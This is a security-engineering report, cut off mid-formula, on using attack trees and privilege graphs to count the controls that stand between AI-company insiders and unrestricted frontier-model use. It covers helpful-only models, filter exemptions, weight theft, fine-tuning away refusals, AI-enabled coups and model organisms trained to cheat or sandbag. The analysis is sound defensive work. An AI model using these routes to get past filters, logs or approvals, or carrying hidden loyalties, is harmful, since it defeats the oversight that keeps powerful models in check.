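# Attack trees and privilege graphs: counting the controls between an AI company's insiders and unrestricted model use

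## The question: what stands between an insider and an unrestricted model

Attack trees, privilege graphs and minimum cuts are security engineering methods for mapping the routes a person could take from the access they already have to something an organisation means to keep from them, and for counting the obstacles on each route. In this report, the organisation is a company that builds frontier AI models (the most capable of their day), the person works there, and the company means to keep them from using a model that will carry out any request with nobody watching.

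When a customer uses such a model, several controls apply. The company has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, separate programs called filters or classifiers check inputs and outputs and block some of them, and the interface meters and logs use. Staff may face far fewer controls. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find fewer restrictions inside the company, for understandable reasons: the company knows who its users are, controls the environment, and gets more useful work out of a model with fewer safeguards. Some employees can also rewrite a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any request), adjust its behavioural guidelines or change which tools it can reach.

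Staff also get the models earlier than the public. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, say the lead is usually weeks or months. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. A description of a public product's safeguards may therefore reveal little about what an employee would have to get past.

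### What unrestricted use means

Unrestricted use means running a frontier model with its refusals, filters and effective logging absent or switched off. Logs that nobody reads don't count as effective, because they don't restrain anyone.

Access to a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow requests without the usual refusals, would give an insider most of what unrestricted use requires, though that use would still be restricted if someone read the logs. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company makes such a variant whenever it tests a production model. Its researchers use the variant to measure dangerous abilities in fields like biology, where the ordinary model would refuse, to produce training data for filters, and to play dangerous users in automated tests. When Anthropic examined the variant of Claude Opus 4.6, it found that the model almost never refused, and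 still rarely did so when the system prompt told it to. Anthropic adds that it does not generally use these models for coding or everyday advice, but it doesn't specify who could run one.

Filters sit outside the model, so a company can exempt one user and leave them on for everyone else. Anthropic does this for customers with a legitimate need, after manual vetting. One large life-sciences company may use up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users hold them, and a government version of Claude is available without the filters to people with US Secret or Top Secret clearance. Those users are outsiders, but people inside the company grant each exemption and maintain the system that lifts the filters. A whole channel can also lack filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on the company's human-feedback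 platforms from May 2025 to April 2026.

Someone with a copy of the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and computers able to run it can use the model without going through the company's filters and logs. The copied model will still refuse some requests, but Delaney and colleagues note that a thief could remove these refusals by fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training.

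### Exclusive access and seizures of power

Delaney and colleagues write that a rogue insider could sabotage research, steal the weights, or misuse the model directly, for example to develop weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that a small group, perhaps a single person, could also use advanced AI to take control of a state, even an established democracy. They name three risk factors: AI workforces openly loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties trained into AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Exclusive access is the most relevant to the question here, and it contributes to the other two. An executive with sole use of the best research models could have them build hidden loyalties that nobody else can detect.

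They argue that if everyone had the same AI, rival actors could hold each other in check, but they expect that balance to fail at two levels. There may be fewer leading AI projects, because training costs keep rising, the first project to automate AI research could pull far ahead, and governments may centralise the work. Within each project, fewer people may have access as models become more dangerous, but the restrictions may not apply to the people at the top. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use on grounds of productivity or legal liability, and a head of state could do so on grounds of national security. Employees would find either hard to prevent. Once AI systems do the research, the company no longer needs to give human researchers access.

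Safeguards that lock researchers out but leave the chief executive a way in make access more exclusive, which is the condition Davidson and colleagues fear. They also argue that if a project decides to withhold a capability from everybody, the guardrails must hold against everybody, or one actor ends up with the capability alone. So the differences in protection between roles deserve as much attention as the protection against any one role.

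When they wrote in April 2025, all of this depended on AI much more advanced than anything then available. AI has since moved closer to that level. Their list of coup-enabling capabilities includes cyber offence, and Delaney and colleagues recount that a year later Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from general sale because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic's own staff had been using it for weeks.

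*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, contains a similar warning about a small group of conspirators, and recommends boundaries on access and dedicated oversight teams. Davidson and colleagues go further into the engineering. Security, they write, must be "robust to even the most senior insiders". Their suggestions include:

- keeping guardrail-free models behind interfaces that log and monitor use, or requiring several people's permission to use one
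- not training such models in the first place
- separation of duties, a rule that no single person may complete every step of a sensitive task
- having more than one person review all code used in development
- taking a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, so that later tampering shows up

They would then have a red team, a group that plays the attacker, try to get through the whole arrangement under realistic conditions. They leave one difficulty open. Any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its original rules, and technical staff fine-tune models constantly in ordinary research. A company can guard its official helpful-only model closely and still have many employees whose jobs give them the means to make another.

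They also concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures on the way to seizing power. But they argue that no single party can remove government oversight, or terms of service that the technology enforces, and that other measures protect powerful people who would resist losing them. They add that a leader would have little excuse to scrap a measure that takes up little of researchers' time. Many people who might seize power may also be opportunists who would act only if it were easy, so even a removable obstacle could deter them. Even leaders have reason to want protection, since nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power.

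That reply depends heavily on the appeal to opportunism, which Davidson and colleagues offer only as a possibility. The point about measures that no one person can remove is stronger. It also gives a rule for counting controls: a control gives no protection against a role that can switch it off on its own authority, however well it works against everyone else.

### Which models belong on the map

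Nobody can map the ways to a model without knowing that it exists. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* contains a list of the kinds of internal model that a company should have in its inventory:

- Infrastructure models, built for internal work such as AI research, spotting anomalies or monitoring other models, with no plan to release them.
- Helpful-only models.
- Model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to misbehave (to cheat on their training objective, for instance, or to underperform on purpose) so that they can study the behaviour.
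- Permissive versions for work that can serve attack or defence, such as GPT-5.5 Cyber, which OpenAI offers to vetted security specialists. Maliciously fine-tuned models belong here too. Companies make these by training on, say, biological data, to learn the worst that a model could do after release.

Some of these may never go through a safety evaluation. For example, a team might make a variant of a public model for a small piece of safety research and never trigger the pre-release tests because it doesn't plan to release the variant. The essay proposes automatically triaging every internal model to decide which ones need full testing. Delaney and colleagues also point to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. They warn that internal models change through many short-lived variants whose small differences add up, which makes an inventory go out of date quickly.

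A list of released products would also omit the most capable models. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web reported that the company had no plans to release it.

### Insider roles

An insider role is a job or account type together with its access. Companies divide the work differently, but five simplified roles cover most of the positions that matter.

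| Role | Access that comes with it |
|---|---|
| Contractor | An account on one or two tools, for instance to rate a model's answers |
| Safety researcher | Helpful-only models and model organisms, often with permission to fine-tune |
| Serving engineer | The software that delivers the model to users, including the points where filters and logs attach |
| Infrastructure administrator | The accounts, permissions and storage underneath everything else, including the storage that holds the weights |
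| Chief executive | Perhaps little technical access, but authority over everyone who has it |

If one person holds two of these roles, the analyst has to combine the access that each role gives. The number of people with access also matters. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report roughly how many employees and contractors can use an internal model, how many can fine-tune it and how many can reach its weights, with a separate figure for versions that have reduced safety filters. They propose that these figures go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a detailed account of insider defences could guide a malicious insider.

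### Controls and routes

A control is any check that a person must pass or defeat, such as an approval, a filter, a second-person review or a log that someone reads. Anthropic sorts its security controls into preventive ones, which stop an attack, detective ones, which detect it, and responsive ones, which contain the damage. For counting, the most important distinction is between blocking and detecting controls. A blocking control prevents a step unless the person passes or defeats it. For example, Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights. A detecting control, such as an alert on unusual activity, lets the step go ahead and helps only if somebody notices and responds in time. Whether it should count depends on that timing, so it helps to record the two kinds separately.

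A route is a set of steps that leads from an insider role to unrestricted use. The control count of a role is the fewest distinct controls that its holder must defeat on any route open to them. In symbols, for a role *r*,

*C*(*r*) = min |*K*(*R*)|, taken over every route *R* open to *r*,

where *K*(*R*) is the set of controls on route *R* and the bars mean the number of items in the set. Because *K*(*R*) is a set, an approval that turns up twice on the same route counts once. The minimum has a harsher effect. Suppose a safety researcher would have to defeat five controls to obtain the weights, but only one to use a helpful-only model without effective logging. The researcher's control count is one. If the company adds three more controls around the weights, it is still one.

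### Points, arrows, AND and OR

Maps of routes consist of points and arrows. A point stands for something a person can hold or achieve, such as an account, a permission or the final goal. An arrow from one point to another means that the holder of the first can use it to get the second, and the analyst marks on the arrow any control in the way. Where several things lead to the same point, the map must also show whether any one of them is enough (OR) or the person needs them all (AND). Two lines show both:

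An insider can get unrestricted use of the model through an unlogged helpful-only account or a private copy of the weights. Getting a private copy requires both permission to read the weights and a colleague's approval.

The OR gives two routes, one that needs only the account and one that needs both the permission and the approval.

Suppose an infrastructure administrator already has permission to read the weights, and two automatic checks guard the unlogged account. The route through the weights has one remaining control, the approval, which involves a second person. The route through the account has two controls, but the administrator could attempt it alone. Because the route with the fewest controls is not the one with the fewest people, a single number would leave out one of them.

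For each role, an analysis should give the routes to an unrestricted model, the fewest distinct controls on any route, and the fewest people who must cooperate, counting the insider. This administrator has two routes, the fewest controls on either is one, and the administrator can act alone.

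## Attack trees: breaking a goal into the steps it needs

Two lines of text can describe an administrator with two routes to an unrestricted model, but they can't describe a whole company. Security engineers often draw larger cases as attack trees. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top. Below the goal are the things that would achieve it, and below each of those are the things that would achieve that one. The branches end in leaves, which are single steps that the analyst doesn't divide further. Each join is either an OR or an AND.

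Attack trees come from fault trees, which safety engineers have used since 1961 to show how failures of parts combine into the failure of a whole system. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the security version to Weiss, who published "threat logic trees" in 1991. Weiss's first example had administrator privileges on a Unix computer at the top. Its leaves included obtaining the password file and corrupting an operator or the system administrator, so the method covered insiders from the start. *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998) was the first paper to use the name "attack trees", and Schneier, one of the co-authors, made it popular in his article *Attack Trees* (1999).

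### Building a tree

In Schneier's example, the attacker's goal is to open a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of them is enough, so an OR joins them. Learning the combination divides further into finding it written down or getting it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop, which is an AND because the attacker must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination in it.

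To build attack trees, the analyst lists the possible goals and gives each its own tree. The analyst then tries to think of every attack on the goal, adds these as branches, and does the same for each branch. Someone else reviews the tree and adds what the analyst missed, and they may repeat this over several months. Schneier admits that they may still forget an attack. This is a serious weakness for a count of controls, because the missing branch may be the shortest one. Even if every step on a tree is realistic, the tree therefore gives only an upper limit on a role's control count.

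Kordy and colleagues advise dividing a branch as long as this adds useful information, until each leaf is easy to understand and put a value on. "Get the weights" is too broad to judge, but the people who run the approval system can assess a step like "Obtain a second employee's approval to read the weights." Different experts can work on different branches, and anyone who reuses a finished branch needs only the value at its top.

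Drawing all the branches also shows people the easier attacks they have been overlooking. People worried about PGP, an email encryption program, argued about the length of its keys. Schneier's tree showed many easier ways to read a message than breaking the encryption, such as tampering with the recipient's computer. A company makes the same mistake if it keeps adding controls around its weights while a helpful-only model remains easy to access.

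### Calculating from the leaves upwards

Schneier begins by marking each leaf possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if any of its branches is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of its branches are. In the safe example, this leaves cutting the safe open and bribing the owner as the two possible attacks.

The analyst can find the cost of the cheapest attack on the goal in a similar way, working up from the leaves. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, because the attacker can choose which one to take. An AND node costs the sum of its branches, because the attacker has to complete them all.

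The analyst can then try out changes. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the company pays that person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the attacker switches to the next cheapest branch, presumably hiring thugs to make threats, and the cost of reaching the goal rises only to $60,000.

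To count controls instead of dollars, the analyst labels each step with the number of controls in its way. A step that a role can already take gets a zero. The analyst can then use the same tree for every role in a company, with different numbers at the leaves. Salter and colleagues similarly recommend describing adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk, and considering countermeasures only for attacks that fit those adversaries.

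The same procedure works for other quantities, with different rules for combining values at the joins. The last column shows whether the result stays correct when one step appears in several places on the tree.

| Quantity | Rule at an OR | Rule at an AND | Correct with repeated steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | Possible if any branch is | Possible if all branches are | Yes |
| Lowest skill needed | Minimum | Maximum | Yes |
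| Shortest time, working in parallel | Minimum | Maximum | Yes |
| Lowest cost, or fewest controls | Minimum | Sum | Not always |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | Maximum | Product | Not always |

### What a tree stands for

Schneier explained the method by example. Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005) defined it precisely. A tree represents a collection of attacks, and each attack is a collection of steps. Three rules determine which attacks a tree represents.

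- A leaf gives one attack, which consists of that step alone.
- An OR gives all the attacks of all its branches.
- An AND gives every combination of one attack from each branch, merged into a single attack.

Their example is a tree for getting a free lunch in a restaurant. It describes six attacks, one of which is to order a meal and leave through the bathroom window.

The grouping between the top and the leaves has no effect on this meaning. Two analysts can arrange the same attacks differently, and a calculation should give both of them the same answer. Mauw and Oostdijk show that working upwards from the leaves does so if the operation at an AND distributes over the operation at an OR. For costs, this requires that

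*x* + min(*y*, *z*) = min(*x* + *y*, *x* + *z*),

which is always true.

They also give a reasonable-looking calculation whose answer depends on how the analyst draws the tree. Suppose a defender wants to know the cost of blocking every attack. An AND takes the minimum, because blocking any one step stops an attack, and an OR takes the sum, because the defender must stop all the attacks. Now let the attacker need *x* together with either *y* or *z*, and let these steps cost 4, 3 and 3 to block. A tree drawn that way gives min(4, 3 + 3) = 4. If the analyst instead draws two attacks, *x* with *y* and *x* with *z*, the answer is 3 + 3 = 6. Blocking *x* alone stops both attacks at a cost of 4, but the defender can't rely on this calculation to find that, so minimum cuts suit the question better.

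Many attacks on a tree include steps that the attacker doesn't need. A minimal attack set is a set of steps that reaches the goal, but no longer does so if the attacker leaves any one of them out. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, define the meaning of a tree with only ANDs and ORs as its collection of minimal attack sets. These sets determine every successful attack on such a tree, because each successful attack contains a minimal set and adding steps never makes an attack fail. A minimal set need not be the smallest. If one step reaches the goal alone and two other steps reach it only together, both sets are minimal, and a defender who blocks only the single step hasn't stopped the two-step attack.

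### When one step defeats two safeguards

Suppose that a model counts as unrestricted only when its filter and its log are both off. Getting into a platform account, step *a*, lets a person switch off either of them. Getting into a filter account, step *b*, is enough for the filter only, and getting into a logging account, step *c*, for the log only. One approval guards each account, so every step costs 1. The tree is

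AND(OR(*a*, *b*), OR(*a*, *c*)).

For an employee who has none of the accounts, the calculation gives min(1, 1) = 1 for the filter, another 1 for the log, and 1 + 1 = 2 at the top. But the platform account is enough for both, so only one approval stands between this employee and the unrestricted model. (The filter and the log add nothing to the count, since neither protects against a person who can switch it off.)

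Listing the attacks gives the right answer. Taking one step from each half produces *a* with *a*, *a* with *c*, *b* with *a*, and *b* with *c*. The first is just {*a*}, because doing *a* twice is the same as doing it once. The second and third include a step the attacker doesn't need, because *a* is enough alone. The minimal attack sets are therefore {*a*} and {*b*, *c*}, and the smallest has one step.

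The calculation goes wrong because it works out the two halves separately and counts the cost of *a* in both. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which the calculation gives 4 for an attack that costs 2. Counting a step's cost twice can raise the result but never lower it, so a company that uses this method on its own controls may think it is better protected than it is. The problem is likely to arise in practice, because administrators' accounts often affect several controls at once.

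Under Mauw and Oostdijk's definition, 2 is the correct answer, because they let a step occur more than once in an attack and count each occurrence. That would suit a bribe that the attacker has to pay twice, but not access to an account, which stays open once someone is in. They note that one could instead use ordinary sets, in which a step occurs only once, but then combining a value with itself at an AND must leave it unchanged. Taking the maximum meets this condition but addition doesn't, which is why the table shows skill as safe and cost as unsafe.

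### Correct methods and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to list every minimal attack set and add up each one. This is exact, but the list can become enormous. Ten safeguards, each with two separate ways past it, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sets, and twenty give more than a million.

A binary decision diagram holds the same information without writing out the list. It is a chart of yes-or-no questions, one for each step, always in the same order. Every path through it ends in success or failure. Software merges identical parts of the chart and drops any question whose answer makes no difference. For the filter and the log, the first question is whether the attacker takes *a*. If so, the attack succeeds. If not, the next question is whether the attacker takes *b*. Without *b*, the attack fails. With *b*, the last question is whether the attacker also takes *c*, and the attack succeeds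 only if the answer is yes.

To find the lowest cost, the analyst gives success the value 0 and failure the value infinity, and works back from the end. At each question,

value = min(value after "no", value after "yes" + cost of the step).

At *c* this is min(∞, 0 + 1) = 1. At *b* it is min(∞, 1 + 1) = 2, and at *a* it is min(2, 0 + 1) = 1, which is the true count. Step *a* appears only once on any path, so the calculation never counts it twice.

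The calculation is quick when the chart is small, but in the worst case the chart grows exponentially with the number of steps. Its size also depends on the order of the questions, and nobody knows a quick way to find the best order. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding a smallest attack on a tree with repeated steps is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every such tree would also give fast solutions to a very large family of problems for which no fast method is known. In practice the charts are usually compact. If a branch shares no steps with the rest of the tree, the analyst can also calculate its value separately and replace the branch with that number.

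Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond 2014*, a survey of work on attack trees, describe a method by Kordy and Wideł that is practical by hand when few steps repeat. The analyst considers separately what happens if the attacker takes the repeated step and if they don't:

1. Assume that the attacker takes *a*. Set its cost to 0, calculate from the leaves upwards, and add the true cost afterwards. This gives 0 + 1 = 1.
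2. Assume that the attacker doesn't take *a*. Set its cost to infinity and calculate again. This gives 1 + 1 = 2.
3. Keep the smaller result, 1.

Each additional repeated step doubles the number of calculations, so five repeated steps take 32 calculations and twenty take over a million. Steps that every successful attack needs don't add to the count, because the analyst can assume them.

Buldas and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, calculate only a lower bound. They divide the cost of a repeated step among the places where it appears and then calculate as usual. If *a* costs ½ in each half of the tree, the result is ½ + ½ = 1, which is exact here. On other trees it may be too low, while the ordinary calculation may be too high. If the two results agree, they are correct; otherwise, a cautious company should use the lower one until it works out the exact figure.

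### Adding defences and order

A plain attack tree shows controls only as costs. Attack-defence trees, designed by Barbara Kordy, Sjouke Mauw and others, also show the defender's actions. The analyst can attach a defence to an attacker's step, then a way for the attacker to overcome that defence, and so on. In an example from Wideł and colleagues, the attacker can reach the goal by taking steps *a*, *b* and *d*, but one defensive action stops *d*. The attacker must then overcome that defence in one of two ways, so the attack takes four steps.

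Such a tree can be interpreted as a collection of pairs, each containing a set of attacker's steps and a set of defensive actions. The attack a pair describes succeeds if the attacker takes all of the steps and the defender takes none of the actions. If a pair has no defensive actions, no defense on the tree can stop that attack.

Attack-defence trees are useful for analysing insiders because they list a control and the power to cancel it separately. An alert that goes to a team's manager is a defence against everyone in the team except the manager, who can freely ignore it. Kordy and Wideł have also used these trees to decide how to spend a limited budget, for instance by choosing the defences that make the cheapest remaining attack as expensive as possible. Their method assumes that no step appears twice, which limits its use where one account affects many controls.

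Some steps also have to come in a particular order. Wideł and colleagues point out that one of Schneier's trees used an AND to join getting access to a hard drive and reading a file on it, although the access has to come first. Later versions of attack trees add a third kind of join, the sequential AND, for such cases. The order affects the total time. If two approvals take two and three days, an insider who can seek them together waits three days, while one who needs the first before requesting the second waits five.

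A tree with ordered steps can give a misleading count if a step appears more than once. Suppose the filter must be switched off before the log, and the analyst changes the AND in the earlier example to a sequential AND. Under the definition that Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use, every step in the first half must come before every step in the second. Step *a* is in both halves and can't come before itself, so attacks that include it are no longer counted. Only {*b*, *c*} remains and the count rises to 2, although someone in the platform account could still switch off the filter and then the log. The analyst has to separate getting into the account, which happens once, from the two changes that follow. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left efficient calculation on trees with both ordered and repeated steps as an open problem.

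### Whether the steps achieve the goal

If a tree stands only for sets of steps, the goal written at the top has no effect on its meaning. An analyst could replace "open the safe" with "get a free lunch" and the tree would formally stand for the same attacks. In 2019, Mantel and Probst, in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, pointed out that this was also true of several later definitions. They argue that an analyst must state what it takes for an attack to achieve its goal in a particular run of events, and that this involves three choices:

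- Purity: whether other actions may come between the steps of the attack.
- Persistence: whether it is enough to reach the goal for a moment, or whether it must then continue to hold.
- Causality: how closely the goal must follow from the attack. The loosest option requires no connection at all, and the strictest requires the goal to hold directly after the last step.

Their example is a bank robbery in which Eva enters a bank, draws a pistol, takes a million dollars and leaves. In another sequence, she enters and leaves, draws the pistol outside, puts it away, goes back in, applies for a loan, takes the million and leaves. All four steps of the robbery still occur in the right order. Under a rule that allows any other actions between those steps, this counts as a successful robbery, even though the money is a loan.

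How long access lasts matters most when the goal is unrestricted use. A fault may give an employee one unfiltered answer, while a standing exemption may give them unrestricted use for months. The controls against each may be quite different, so a control count means little until the company says which kind of access it covers. None of the five tree-building methods that Mantel and Probst examined required the goal to stay met once reached.

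Their main fix is to choose an explicit success rule and check the tree against a model of how the system behaves. A tree is correct if each of its attacks succeeds in some possible run, and complete if it includes every attack that could succeed. They also propose calling trees "exploit trees" if they include actions by people other than the attacker. In their example of theft from a cash machine, a hidden camera reveals a customer's PIN only if the customer types it. A colleague's approval is also another person's action, so a company that includes approvals in its trees is drawing exploit trees. These changes make the assumptions easier to inspect, but the check is only as accurate as the model, and approvals depend on how people handle requests when they are busy, which is hard to model exactly.

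### What the labels refer to

Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, argue more basically that it is often unclear what kind of thing a label refers to. They compare attack trees with an ontology of risk, a formal account of the kinds of things that risks involve and how these relate, and find that the trees also lack terms for vulnerabilities, assets and the people who stand to lose something. Analysts get little guidance on how to divide a goal and can't easily connect a tree to other data or other methods of assessing risk.

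One of their examples is a published tree about an industrial control system, with leaves called "Database" and "Workstation". These are objects, and the tree doesn't show what the attacker has to do with them. A leaf called "unlogged account" would have the same problem at an AI company. It could mean that such an account exists, that the insider already has it, or that the insider would have to obtain it. If the insider already has it, the leaf adds no controls to the count. Otherwise, every control on obtaining it should be counted.

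Oliveira and colleagues suspect that two people drawing a tree of the same scenario would produce completely different ones, though they haven't tested this. They doubt that adding more symbols would help, because the new symbols would be ambiguous too. They also think earlier attempts to tie trees to a formal model of the system only move the ambiguity from one model to another. They propose that analysts first describe the whole risk in a modelling language based on the ontology, and that software then extract the attack tree from that description. Each leaf would then link back to a record of who is acting, with what ability and against what target.

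This would be much more work than drawing a tree, and they describe the design but report no trial of it. A company can get some of the benefit with less work by writing each leaf as a full sentence that names the role, the action and the control the person must get past, such as "A serving engineer obtains a second engineer's approval to change the filter settings."

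## Privilege graphs: mapping who can obtain whose access

An attack tree contains only the attacks somebody has thought of. A privilege graph starts from the permissions that people and programs already hold, many of which software can collect from a company's own systems, so it can include routes that no analyst would have thought to draw. The same graph works for every role, because the analyst only has to change the starting point.

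### Access that leads to more access

*Privilege Graph* (Dacier and Deswarte, 1994) introduced the method. Each point in the graph is a set of privileges, such as everything one user may do, or the right to read one user's project files. An arrow from X to Y means that anyone who can obtain X can also obtain Y. To find out whether a contractor could read a model's weights, the analyst looks for a chain of arrows from the contractor's privileges to a point that includes the right to read the weights. Computers can find such a chain quickly, even in very large graphs.

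Dacier and Deswarte define a point in the graph by describing what it covers instead of listing each item. If a point stands for "every project file that Bob may read" and Bob gains access to another project file, the point covers the new file without anyone updating the graph.

Some arrows are security flaws, such as a password that is easy to guess. Others only record that the members of a group have the group's privileges. But many arrows are features that people use on purpose. Dacier and Deswarte give three examples from the Unix operating system:

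- John is going on holiday and wants Fred to handle anything urgent. He adds Fred's name to a file of trusted users called .rhosts, and Fred can then log in as John from another machine without John's password. This is safer than telling Fred the password.
- A novice doesn't understand the settings of the window system and links to an expert's settings file. The novice's data is probably safer as a result, but the expert could now add commands that run with most of the novice's privileges.
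- Users need to change their own passwords, which are in a file that only the system's most powerful account may alter. A small program does it for them with that account's privileges, so that nobody needs those privileges all the time. Anyone who can modify the program can get them.

A company therefore can't simply delete every arrow. It has to decide which ones to accept, based on where they lead.

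A chain of arrows can also give someone access to the account of a user who doesn't trust them. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, describe a user U1 who trusts U2 and lists them in .rhosts. U2 trusts U3 in the same way. U3 can therefore log in as U2 and from there as U1, although U1 may never have heard of U3. Both decisions may have been sensible. At an AI company, a safety researcher might let a colleague run jobs from their account, and the colleague might do the same for a contractor. The contractor could then reach every helpful-only model that the researcher can.

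Steps with two requirements are awkward to draw, because an arrow starts from a single point. Suppose a company encrypts its weights, so that a person needs both the file and the key to read them. Dacier and Deswarte would ask separately whether the person can get the file and whether they can get the key, and the person can read the weights only if both answers are yes. This is enough to show whether a way exists but not to count the controls, because the two chains of arrows may share a control, which would be counted twice, like a repeated step in an attack tree.

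### Permission to change permissions

Someone who can write to John's .rhosts file can add their own name to it. The graph should therefore include an arrow from them to John's privileges, even if the file doesn't list them today. Similarly, an infrastructure administrator may lack permission to read the weights but be able to grant it to themselves. A list of everyone who can currently read the weights would omit this administrator.

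The new permission may allow further changes, which may allow others. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied how far this can go. They represent a computer system as a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a person's program, for instance) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell contains the rights that the subject has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table, and each command may first check that certain rights are present. For example:

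*If Sam owns a file, Sam may enter "read" in Joe's cell for that file.*

Commands can enter or delete rights, and create or destroy subjects and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't contain it before. Any system that lets people share files must allow some leaks, so a leak isn't necessarily bad.

Harrison and colleagues recommend first removing the subjects who could pass on the right but whom the owner trusts not to, because otherwise the answer is usually a trivial yes. An AI company would do this when asking whether a contractor could reach the weights without an administrator's help. It should then put the administrators back and repeat the analysis starting from each of them, because a study of insiders can't assume that the most powerful ones are honest.

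Harrison and colleagues proved that no general procedure can decide, for every access matrix and every set of commands, whether a right can leak. They made an access matrix behave like a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with an unlimited memory tape. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape, its rights over itself record the symbol written there, and ownership links the subjects in a line. The commands reproduce the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever it needs more tape. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. A procedure that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which mathematicians had already proved impossible.

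The result depends on the freedom to create new subjects. If nothing can be created, a procedure can always answer the question, but Harrison and colleagues showed that it belongs to a class of problems for which the time needed probably grows exponentially. They also found a procedure that answers it for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they considered such systems unrealistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the proof of how hard this restricted case is.

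A company can still check its own permissions despite this result. Harrison and colleagues say it may be possible to prove a particular system safe, or to find a method that works for a whole class of systems. But the result gives companies a reason to keep the rules for changing permissions simple.

### Take and grant

In the same year, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size. It became known as the take-grant model. Instead of letting the designer invent any commands, the model has only four rules, which Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, states roughly as follows:

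- **Take:** if Ana has the "take" right over Carl, she can give herself any right that Carl has.
- **Grant:** if Ana has the "grant" right over Carl, she can give Carl any right that she has.
- **Create:** Ana can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** Ana can remove rights that she has over something.

Suppose Carl can read the weights and Ana has only the grant right over him, which lets her give him rights but not take his. She can still get his access if they both cooperate. Ana creates a new object over which she has both take and grant rights, and gives Carl the grant right over it. Carl gives the object his right to read the weights, and Ana takes that right from the object.

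When everyone cooperates, the direction of a take or grant arrow doesn't matter. Bishop's *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes islands, which are groups of subjects connected by take or grant rights, either directly or through other members. Any member of an island can obtain any right that another member has. Certain chains of take and grant rights through passive objects can also form bridges between islands. A program can therefore determine whether a person can obtain a right by looking for islands and bridges that connect them to someone who has it, instead of trying every sequence of commands.

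Snyder also gives a test for theft, in which nobody who has a right at the start gives it away. A thief can steal a right if they can obtain the take right over someone who has it. Under this definition, the owner may still be tricked into passing on something else that leads to the theft. For example, an engineer who would never share access to the weights might willingly give a colleague control of a test account, without knowing that the account can act as the engineer. Snyder also calculates the smallest number of people who must act together to transfer a right.

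The model is fast because it is crude, and Dacier and Deswarte complain that it can't restrict which rights people pass on. In Snyder's version, Ana can choose to grant only some of her rights, but no rule can stop her from granting the rest. The model therefore can't represent a manager who may give people access to one folder and nothing else. In a privilege graph, a point can stand for just that folder.

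A privilege graph works best when the rights people pass on do not themselves let them pass on more rights. For instance, if an arrow gives someone ownership of a group, and owners can add members, obtaining ownership may create new arrows. The analyst then has to add these, and any arrows they create in turn, until there are none left to add. Dacier and Deswarte say the method can handle such cases but becomes cumbersome.

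### Mean effort to failure

A path in a privilege graph may contain steps that would take an attacker minutes or years. The group at LAAS therefore gave each arrow a success rate, λ, and assumed that the chance of completing the step before spending an amount of effort *e* is

*P*(*e*) = 1 − exp(−λ*e*).

The average effort for the step is then 1/λ, so a step with a rate of ¼ per day takes four days on average. The formula also implies that past failures don't change the expected remaining effort, which is the same after a week without success as on the first day.

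The mean effort to failure, or METF, is the average effort an attacker is expected to spend before reaching the target. To calculate it, suppose that an attacker at point *k* is working on two steps with rates λ₁ and λ₃. The chance that neither has succeeded after effort *e* is

exp(−λ₁*e*) × exp(−λ₃*e*) = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₃)*e*).

So the two steps together behave like one step with a rate of λ₁ + λ₃. The first success takes 1/(λ₁ + λ₃) on average, and the chance that it is the step with rate λ₁ is λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₃). The attacker then continues from a new point. The same reasoning works for any number of steps, and gives

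METF(*k*) = *E*(*k*) + Σ *P*(*k*, *i*) × METF(*i*),

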